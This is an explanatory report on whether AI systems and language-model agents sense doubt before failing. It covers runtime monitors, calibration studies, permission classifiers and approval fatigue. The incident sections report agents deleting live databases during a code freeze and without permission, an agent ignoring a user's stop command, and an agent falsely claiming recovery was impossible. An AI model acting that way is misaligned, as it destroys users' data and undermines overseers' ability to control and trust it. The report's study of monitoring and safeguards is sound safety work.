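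Another kind of monitor, being developed for automatic landing systems, examines what happens inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) considers a network that predicts numerical values from a camera image. The proposed monitor would discard a prediction if the internal features the network normally relies on were absent, even if the image looked normal and the output was confident.

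This proposal uses nearly the same term as Guérin and colleagues, "out of model scope", but gives it a different meaning. They define scope by whether the model's answer is correct, while the landing monitor checks whether certain features are present. A network can detect all the right features and still misjudge a distance. Missing features are therefore another indirect sign of error, and engineers need to test how often they coincide with mistakes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which also deals with vision-based landing, favours evaluating monitors by whether they anticipate errors in the deployed model.

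### Counting alarms in replayed drives

The crash reports don't include false-alarm rates, but replays can provide them. Engineers run a monitor on recordings of ordinary drives and of drives in which the software failed or a person took over, then measure how often it raises false alarms and how far in advance it warns of a failure or takeover. They can do the same with simulated crashes.

The unit in which engineers count false alarms makes a large difference. Suppose a monitor rates the situation every second, and engineers set its threshold so that 1% of uneventful seconds exceed it. That amounts to 36 seconds in every hour of uneventful driving, and a car that sounded an alarm on each of them would be unusable.

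Engineers could require three high ratings in a row to reduce false alarms. But consecutive ratings aren't independent, because a junction that looks strange still looks strange a second later. If every high rating has a 50% chance of being followed by another, there will be 18 runs of high ratings an hour, and a quarter of them will last at least three seconds. The driver would get 4.5 false alarms an hour. If the ratings were independent, there would be one about every 278 hours, less than a thousandth as many.

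Waiting for the third rating also delays the alarm by two seconds. In Tempe, that would have used up nearly all of the 2.1-second lead time left after the second label change. A replay study therefore needs to report lead time and false alarms at the same setting, because a monitor that has a long lead time at a low threshold may have few false alarms only at a high one.

Also, if half the clips in a test come just before a failure, a much larger share of the monitor's alarms will be correct than on real roads, where failures are rare.

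Recorded takeovers are also an imperfect substitute for failures. A cautious driver may take over when the car would have coped, and the recording cannot show what would have happened without the takeover. A simulator can let the car crash, but its images differ from a real camera's, so a monitor that works in simulation may not work on the road. With either kind of data, a fair test in novel conditions would have to leave whole types of failure out of the monitor's training. Otherwise the test measures how well the monitor recognises types of failure its designers already know.

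### Failures that no monitor noticed

Collections of incidents cover a wider range of systems than any one experiment but lack its controls. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies 36 incidents from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and company reports. It rates 19 of them (53%) as "silent", meaning no monitoring alert went off and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. This count excludes the collection's 14 composite cases, which are based on anonymised business failures.

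| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation, where the measuring system itself failed | 5 | 5 |
| Change in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |
| Infrastructure, such as servers | 4 | 0 |

The figure measures whether monitoring detected a failure, not whether the model was confident. Bajaj coded seven attributes of each incident, including severity and time to detection, but none records the system's own uncertainty. A failure like that of Uber's car, whose software logged uncertainty about an object but alerted no one, would count as silent. A chatbot's invention of a legal case would also count as silent, whether its internal probabilities were high or low.

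One source is the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose false figures led to the prosecution of more than 700 people who ran post offices. An accounting system would not normally compute a probability that its accounts are right, so Horizon probably had no confidence estimate to examine.

The percentage is also less certain than it looks. Bajaj labelled every incident herself. A second person independently classified 20 incidents by type of failure and agreed with her on all of them, but did not check whether the failures were silent. Relabelling two silent incidents as not silent would turn the majority into a minority. All five evaluation failures are silent by definition, because the measuring system itself failed. Without them, the silent share is 14 out of 31, or 45%.

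Even with perfect labels, 36 incidents are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%. They are not a random sample, and the selection could distort the share in either direction. As with accident reports, the collection may omit failures that an alert stopped early, which would make silent failures look more common than they are. It also omits failures that nobody has discovered yet, which could have the opposite effect.

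Bajaj also distinguishes failures that no available signal could have revealed from those that a monitor could have detected if someone had installed it. Only the first kind comes close to the verdict "neither". She judges that most of the evaluation, integration and model-behaviour failures in the collection were detectable. For example, developers using GPT-4 in March 2023 noticed changes in its behaviour and reported them on forums about a week after they began, but no alert went off. Error-rate monitoring could not have caught the changes, because the model was still answering normally. Bajaj recommends tracking the length and meaning of a model's answers over time, which might have revealed the changes without any estimate of the model's confidence.

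## Whether language-model agents register doubt before they fail

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search or a command, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses the next action. One attempt at a task, called a *run*, can involve dozens of actions. Bajaj recommends monitoring an agent's answers from outside, which doesn't require an estimate of the agent's confidence. But an agent meant to ask for help when it is unsure needs such an estimate. Nothing in the loop automatically computes the chance that the run will succeed, so developers have to choose a substitute.

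### What could serve as an agent's confidence

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for each possible next token. If the leading candidates have similar probabilities, the model may be unsure, or it may just be choosing between two ways of phrasing the same fact.

Developers can instead ask the model to state its chance of success as a number. They can run the same task several times and check whether the answers agree, although eight runs take eight times as much computation and developers can't compare the answers until every run finishes. They can train a *probe*, a small model that predicts success from the numbers inside the network. Or they can treat a question from the agent as a sign of doubt, much as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred models' confidence from their hand-overs.

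These measures can disagree. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), probes correctly judged whether a candidate answer to a planning problem was valid 66% of the time, while the models' stated judgments were right 50% of the time. The networks therefore contained information that was not reflected in their answers. However, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested probes that predict success before a model starts writing, and found that simple ones worked less well when the model reasoned at length before answering.

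Training can also change which measure of confidence best predicts success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to state confidence that matched the eventual outcome of its runs in simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping. Before training, token probabilities predicted success better than stated confidence in all three. After training, stated confidence had an AUC of 0.85 for shopping, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Token probabilities had an AUC of 0.43, which means they tended to be higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded.

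### How errors combine over a run

Even if an agent's confidence in each step is accurate, it may say little about the whole run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, demonstrate this with a counterexample. A similar one is an agent that needs ten correct steps to finish a task, gets each step right 90% of the time, and states 90% confidence every time:

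- If errors are independent, it finishes 35% of runs, because 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.
- If all its errors fall in the same one run out of ten, it finishes 90%.
- If exactly one step goes wrong in every run, it finishes none.

The agent is perfectly calibrated for single steps in all three cases. The chance that a whole run fails also depends on how errors at different steps are related. Lin and colleagues found that errors in real runs are correlated, which is plausible because each step builds on the agent's earlier output. An agent that misreads a file at step two may treat the misreading as fact for the rest of the run.

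Small amounts of overconfidence also compound over many steps. If errors are independent and an agent states 95% confidence in steps that are right 90% of the time, its stated confidence implies a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without error, while the true chance is 12%.

Multiplying the confidence in each step can also underestimate an agent's chance of success, since the agent can notice an error and repair it. In most experiments, researchers therefore ask directly for the chance that the whole run will succeed.

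### Predictions before, during and after a task

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models could predict, to some extent, which questions they would answer correctly. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended this idea from single questions to agents that repair software. They gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems that usually require changes to several files. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. It could read the code but not run tests.

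| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Estimates fell during the run by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the apparent growth in doubt did little to identify failures. Claude's fell slightly more on successful tasks (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). Its estimates averaged 17% at the last checkpoint, so at least 66 of the 100 must have been below 50%. Calling a person whenever the estimate was below 50% would therefore have interrupted most runs, and failing runs hardly more often than successful ones. Gemini's estimates separated failures from successes somewhat better at that point, with an AUC of 0.64, but 100 tasks are too few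 to measure such differences precisely.

The estimates rose again once the second agent saw a finished solution. In one case, before work began, it estimated a 45% chance of success because the task required a technical name it could not look up. After reading a plausible solution, it estimated 82%, but the solution failed. Across the three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

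The second agent was less overconfident when told to look for bugs instead of checking whether the solution was correct. The share of failed solutions that it rated at 70% or higher dropped from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new instruction only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, which a simple recalibration could also have done. For the other two models, estimates fell further on failed solutions than on successful ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

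Agreement between models was not a reliable check either. Before starting, the three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. The models agreed because they made the same error, as the two frozen vanes did on the XL Airways flight.

### Learning from failure

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models become less confident after a few failures. They offered each model nine small programming contracts in a row and showed it the results of its earlier attempts. A success earned a dollar and a failure cost one. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them.

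At the end, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to turn down about half of the contracts and earned more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, so most of the loss came from the estimates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold fails in the same way when its input is too high.

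In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to update their predictions after every action on 499 programming tasks. Only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less overconfident as it worked. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, partly because their confidence slowly rose on tasks they went on to fail. Models trained to reason before they answer did no better than the others. In the later study by Kaddour and colleagues, estimates fell instead. That study used different models and asked a second agent for the estimates, while Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself, so whether confidence rises or falls may depend on the set-up.

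Barkan and colleagues caution that the confidence a model states may not be the confidence that guides its decisions. In their tests with contracts, however, stated confidence predicted those decisions well.

### Doubt that comes at the end

Once an agent has finished, its stated confidence can help indicate whether its answer is right. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five models 646 difficult questions, most of which required long web searches, and recorded several measures of confidence at every step. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure exceeded 0.60. Combining several measures did not help.

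The models' stated confidence was also much too high. Halfway through, they gave themselves a 77% chance of success on average, but only 31% of runs succeeded. If a developer had stopped every run with confidence below 80% at the halfway point, 68% of the stopped runs would have been failures. About 62% of all runs failed, so this rule would have been little better than stopping runs at random.

Li and colleagues attribute much of this to agents changing direction during a run. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for ambassadors with 70% confidence, gave up, searched for the laureate, and then combined the clues. Its early confidence was about a search it later abandoned. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one such change, and the average was 8.5 per run. Confidence became more informative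 after the last change, but it is impossible to tell during a run which change will be the last.

Confidence halfway through was more informative for command-line work, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. Commands can alter files, so early choices constrain later ones, and the agents changed direction less often.

For a web search, measuring confidence at the end of the run may be early enough, because a failed run has only used computation and the agent can start again. Li and colleagues found that restarting after a low final score produced more correct answers for the same number of steps than pausing to reconsider whenever confidence dropped during the run. But this approach assumes that a failed run does no damage. If an agent deletes a customer's records at step 12, a low confidence score at step 30 comes too late to prevent the deletion.

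### Hard tasks and failing runs

Some of the apparent ability to predict failure comes from recognising hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns a 10% risk of failure to every run of the first task and 90% to every run of the second has an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. But it uses no information about what the agent does during a run, so it cannot identify which attempt at the easier task will fail.

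The researchers then used large public collections of runs to compare the same model's successful and failed attempts at the same task. Early in a run, monitors based on the agent's behaviour or internal activations had an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping runs early saved enough computation to be worthwhile only at an AUC of about 0.84 to 0.93. The signal was stronger later in the run and for weaker agents. Li and colleagues' higher scores on the command line may also partly reflect differences in difficulty, because they come from comparing runs of different tasks.

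Hathidara found the same division in stated confidence. In the simulated household, training reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to less than 12. From its first step, the trained agent recognised which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had much more trouble telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Such an agent could send hard tasks to a person before it starts, but it would be less useful for catching an unusual mistake in a task it normally completes.

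### When the tasks are unfamiliar

These experiments mostly varied how difficult the tasks were, not how much they differed from the models' training data. Because a task can be hard but familiar, or new but seemingly easy, the results cannot show directly whether an agent's confidence falls when it encounters something new.

A little evidence comes from robots. *VLAConf* (2026) estimates the chance that a robot controlled by a model that processes images and language will complete a task. Its estimates remained informative when the researchers changed the objects, camera position, lighting or instructions, but they first recalibrated it with examples from each changed set of tasks. A robot would not have those examples the first time it met such conditions. Even after recalibration, a few tasks seem to have failed despite high estimates under some changes of lighting and wording.

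A shift can also come from the agent itself. Developers often train agents further by rewarding successful runs, which can change how the agents search, reason and use tools. A confidence estimator built on the old agent's runs then has to judge unfamiliar runs, even if the tasks are the same. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) describes the reliability of existing confidence signals under such shifts as an open question. A developer would therefore have to check an agent's calibration again after each update.

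### How often agents ask in practice

Experiments usually make agents report their confidence, but in ordinary use an agent has to decide for itself when to ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

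New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. They apparently checked fewer actions in advance and stepped in when something looked wrong, which works only if they notice the problem in time.

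Anthropic also reported why Claude Code stopped itself and why users interrupted it. Claude Code stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get passwords or other access in 12%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). Claude classified the reasons, and the data come from a single company's product.

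How often an agent asks questions cannot show whether it asks at the right moments. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 tasks, will cause damage in 50 of them unless someone intervenes, and asks a question in 100. With that same 10% rate, its questions could cover all 50 dangerous tasks, which would make them excellent warnings, or only about five if it asks at random.

Asking more questions on complex tasks is only slightly better evidence that an agent registers doubt before it fails. The agent may just be recognising that a task is hard, which is easier than recognising that a run is going wrong. If damage is ten times as common on complex tasks, asking twice as often may not be enough. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

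A better test would record what happened when the agent did *not* ask. Users' corrections provide part of this record, since some presumably came when a question would have been useful. But they leave out mistakes that nobody noticed or that took effect too quickly to interrupt.

### A deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025, a programming agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an organisation for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SFist (2025) reports that he had also declared a freeze on all changes.

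Press accounts give no token probabilities or stated confidence from before the deletion, so the entry for internal confidence is "unknown". But the freeze was a usable warning, because it was in force before the agent acted and any change to the database conflicted with it. A check for such changes would have stopped harmless ones too, as Lemkin had asked.

Software could have stopped the command in time and held it until Lemkin replied, but Lemkin could have stopped it himself only if he happened to be watching. The obvious response was to ask him, and nothing in the reports suggests that the deletion was urgent. The agent did not need to doubt its own ability in order to ask, because it may have been capable of carrying out the command and still have had no permission to do so.

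### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The second case occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a programming tool, was doing routine work in a *staging environment*, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details did not match. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume instead of stopping to ask.

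The volume held the company's live data. Railway, which hosted it, also kept the backups there and let a single request delete everything without confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The deletion took nine seconds, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

The mismatch existed before the harm, but it probably did not stand out, because login problems are common in software development and an alarm at every one would be a nuisance. The deletion request was a more distinctive signal, because requests to delete live storage during a task in the test environment are presumably rare, though nobody has published a count. According to TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* (2026), the agent sent the request with an access code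 it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the code allowed deletions.

An alarm after the deletion began would have given a person at most nine seconds to respond. A check before the agent sent the request could have held it for as long as necessary. The agent could also have asked for the right login details, which is a common reason for Claude Code to stop.

The agent's internal confidence is again "unknown". Its ability to recognise hard tasks would have helped little, because the task was routine. Finding out whether its doubt rose between the mismatch and the deletion would have required a record from that run. TechYes also warns that some details of the incident come from the chatbot's own account, and this warning applies particularly to its reason for deleting the volume. The data were eventually recovered.

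### Explanations written afterwards

Both agents produced explanations that sound like evidence about their state of mind. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes its agent's account as a written confession in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. But neither explanation measures the agent's confidence before the deletion. A language model writes such a text in response to the conversation so far, which by then includes the damage and often an accusation. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" A model is likely to apologize when asked a question like this, whatever it computed beforehand.

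Replit's agent also wrongly claimed that recovery was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a way to restore an earlier version, including the database, and Replit did recover the data, according to a press report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent's account of its earlier internal state deserves even less trust than its claim about recovery, because nobody can check it.

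Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked language models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether they would find a question difficult or refuse to answer it. The models generally did poorly, and larger or more capable ones were not consistently better.

To find out whether an agent was unsure, its developer would have to save an estimate of the agent's confidence before each important action, along with the action itself. The developer would also need the same records from thousands of runs in which nothing went wrong, to check whether the estimate before a deletion was unusual.

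## Choosing between self-triggered escalation, external triggers and fixed rules

Any of three safeguards could have held back the deletion at PocketOS. The agent could have asked a question if it was unsure, a second program could have checked the request, or the storage company could have required confirmation.

Self-triggered escalation works best when the agent notices a problem nobody foresaw, such as two customers with the same name and address. The agent has usually read more about the task than anyone watching it, and it doesn't need a list of possible problems. This method typically fails when the agent is confident but wrong, because it then doesn't ask anyone.

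External triggers for agents include a second model that reviews commands, an alarm for unusual changes in behaviour, and a person with a stop button. They can catch confident mistakes, as the wheel-speed check did when it stopped the Cruise taxi. They fail if the monitor lacks the relevant information or raises so many alarms that people ignore them. People may also not be watching when the agent makes a mistake. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that some form of human oversight covered 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks, but only 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler.

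A fixed rule for an agent can be a list of permitted commands, a spending limit or a mandatory confirmation before irreversible actions. It applies even when the agent is certain, and engineers can test it in advance. But it does nothing about hazards it does not cover, and it may interrupt so much harmless work that people switch it off.

A rule also needs software outside the agent to enforce it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Lemkin's code freeze at Replit was apparently also just an instruction to the model.

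### When a question is worth its cost

The threshold DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju calculate for language models is a version of Chow's 1970 rule for when a system should decline to decide. If an error has probability *e* and causes a loss *L*, and asking causes a loss *c*, the system should ask when the expected loss from an error, *e* × *L*, is greater than *c*, that is, when *e* is greater than *c*/*L*.

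The system only needs to know whether *e* is above or below a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for asking a question is 0.2 times the penalty for an error. The system should then act if it is more than 80% likely to be right, whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. The penalty for asking can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so a question at 3 a.m. could carry a higher penalty than one at noon.

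However, the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are estimated from data, as an agent's always are. The problem gets worse as errors become more harmful. If an error is 200 times as bad as asking a question, the agent should act only when its chance of error is below 0.5%. A developer would need about 600 error-free trials to be 95% sure of this, since 0.995^600 is about 5%. If an error is 200,000 times as bad, the developer would need about 600,000 error-free trials. Nobody has that many trials in conditions that have not occurred before. In practice, Chow's rule therefore amounts to a fixed rule of always asking before the most harmful actions.

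Models do not apply the rule reliably even when they are told their likely accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and found the accuracy at which each would hand over half its decisions. That threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as asking a question, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct decisions about when to ask from 65% to 87%.

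After further training, the small model Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost every time when the prompt included an accuracy figure. Without that figure, it made up its own, and its choices were right about 84% of the time. It had learned the arithmetic but still lacked a reliable probability to put into the calculation.

A developer can instead get that probability from a second model. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains one to estimate how likely the moderating model's answer is to be correct. The case goes to a person if the estimate is below a threshold based on the costs of errors and reviewers' time. Shaikh has tested a similar estimate on a small programming model that can hand over to a larger one before finishing its answer. Handing over midway gave better results than waiting for a complete answer, at the same cost. Both estimates come from examples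 with known outcomes, so they can fail in conditions those examples do not cover.

### A thousand irreversible actions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 irreversible actions. It loses 1,000 points for an error and 5 for asking a question, so it should ask whenever the chance of error is above 0.5%. It always reports a chance of 0.1%, which is accurate in familiar conditions, but in novel conditions the true chance is 20%. By its own estimate, the expected loss from acting is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 point, which is less than the 5 it would lose by asking, so it never asks.

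If *n* is the share of actions in novel conditions, the true expected cost of each action is

(1 − *n*) × 1 + *n* × 200 = 1 + 199*n*.

Asking every time adds a loss of 5 per action. If reviewers catch every error, asking prevents a loss of 1 + 199*n* per action, which exceeds 5 once about 2% of actions are novel. If they catch only 80% of errors, it prevents 0.8 × (1 + 199*n*), which exceeds 5 once about 2.6% are novel.

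The table compares four policies when 3% of actions are novel and reviewers catch every error. The monitor in the third row flags 90% of novel actions and mistakenly flags 5% of familiar ones.

| Policy | Questions | Cost of questions | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask when the agent reports doubt | 0 | 0 | 6,970 | 6,970 |
| Ask every time | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
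| Ask when an independent monitor flags an action | 76 | 380 | 1,520 | 1,900 |
| Ask when the true chance of error is above 0.5% | 30 | 150 | 970 | 1,120 |

Self-triggered escalation has the lowest overall loss of the policies if the probabilities are accurate and the highest if they are not. Asking every time needs no probabilities, but most of the questions are about harmless actions. The monitor has a much lower loss if it can detect novel conditions. If it flagged 5% of all actions regardless of novelty, the overall loss would be about 6,870, hardly less than with no monitor.

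### Simple monitors for complex controllers

Engineers faced the problem of relying on a controller they could not fully verify long before language models existed. One solution is *run-time assurance*, in which separate software checks a system while it operates and overrides it before it can do harm. A common design is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes its parts:

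- a complex controller, which performs well but may be too complicated to verify;
- a safety controller, which can do less but is simple enough to test exhaustively;
- a decision module, which checks whether the system is about to leave a set of safe states and, if so, switches to the safety controller.

Suppose a warehouse robot drives at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If the decision module checks the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, the robot moves another 0.2 metres between checks. The module must therefore brake as soon as an obstacle is closer than 2.2 metres. This rule does not depend on the complex controller's confidence, so the robot will stop even if that controller has high confidence that the way is clear.

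The complex controller can be a human pilot, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for fighter aircraft, the safety controller is a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

The guarantee depends on the monitor's sensor data and assumptions. If the robot's distance sensor cannot detect a glass door, the module will not brake for it. On a wet floor, the robot might need 3 metres to stop, so 2.2 metres would not be enough. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because testing beforehand cannot cover every distribution shift, but a shift can also invalidate the monitor's assumptions.

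The safety controller may itself be too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

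This design is harder to apply to language-model agents because no equation defines a safe action on a computer. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing industrial advice from language models, keeps the separation by having the model propose an action and an independent evaluator decide whether it is admissible, but it does not claim the formal guarantees of Simplex. The backup for a software agent is often easy, since the agent can decline to run the command, although stopping halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable. The decision module is more difficult, because a short program can check whether a command deletes storage but not whether the user wanted it deleted.

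### Permission systems for programming agents

Companies now use a second language model to judge what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how its programming agent decides whether to run a command:

1. Actions on a fixed list that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review them later.
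3. A second model, the classifier, checks all other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approval.
4. If the classifier blocks a command, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

The system combines fixed rules with an external trigger, and the agent can still ask questions of its own. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that went dangerously beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true share could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asked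 the agent to "clean up" a proposed change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, these rates give about 48 false alarms for every dangerous action caught. A false alarm here usually means only that the agent makes one more attempt, with no effect on the user, though the same ratio would be intolerable for emergency braking.

OpenAI's agent Codex works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files but cannot use the network. It needs approval to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what happens when a second agent gives that approval. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approves 713 of the remaining 720 and rejects seven, and only three of these rejections end with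 a question to the user. In tests, the reviewer caught 90% of invented cases of an agent going too far.

The reviewing agent never sees what happens inside the sandbox, and testers found ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. An outside test of Claude Code's auto mode also gave a much worse result than Anthropic's own test. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system missed 81% of risky actions in 128 ambiguous scenarios. Many of these actions were file edits, which the classifier never checks. The test used unusually hard cases, so 81% is not an estimate for ordinary work, but it shows how much a monitor's success depends on what it is given to check.

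### Approval fatigue

Both companies introduced these reviewers partly because people stop reading the requests, a problem security researchers call *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. Because most commands are harmless, this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, so Anthropic also ran an experiment.

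The study hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew it only as a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

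At those rates, asking every time looks much worse in the example of 1,000 actions. If reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, asking every time becomes better than never asking only once about 18% of actions are novel. If they catch 5%, half the actions would have to be novel.

Anthropic sells the product that did better in its experiment. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, and might have been more careful with their own data. In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions, auto mode also did better. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

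Independent evidence also suggests that approval is a weak safeguard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but can run any code hidden in the file. Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that users can repeatedly approve requests out of habit or pressure to finish, so software that learns from past approvals may wrongly treat approvals given out of fatigue as evidence of trust.

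People who supervise an agent can also be confidently wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. When they missed a defect, they were often very confident, because they had made only generic checks or misread the evidence.

Fewer and better-placed requests might help. In *When Should Users Check?*, Weitekamp and MacLellan (2025) calculated when an agent should pause for confirmation by weighing the time that checks take against the time needed to repair errors. In a test with 48 people, pauses at these points reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another approach, which is to ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each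 step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. They may be reading plans more carefully, but plans may also give them more to disagree with.

Rules that users set in advance worked less well than decisions on individual actions in a study by Yan. The study had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the users had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action and blocked 60% of those seven. A second group, which decided only on actions that a model referred to them, blocked 54%. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and blocked 40%.

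The third group chose "ask" for 81% of its rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it saw. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered, but people rarely chose them. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 88% of the first group also let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to.

### Hazards that nobody listed

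Fixed rules differ in how well they cover hazards their designers did not foresee. A list of permitted commands stops new commands that a list of forbidden ones would let through. A rule can also refer to the consequence of a mistake instead of its cause. For example, mandatory confirmation before deleting live data works whether the agent misread a label, found the wrong access code or made a mistake nobody has imagined.

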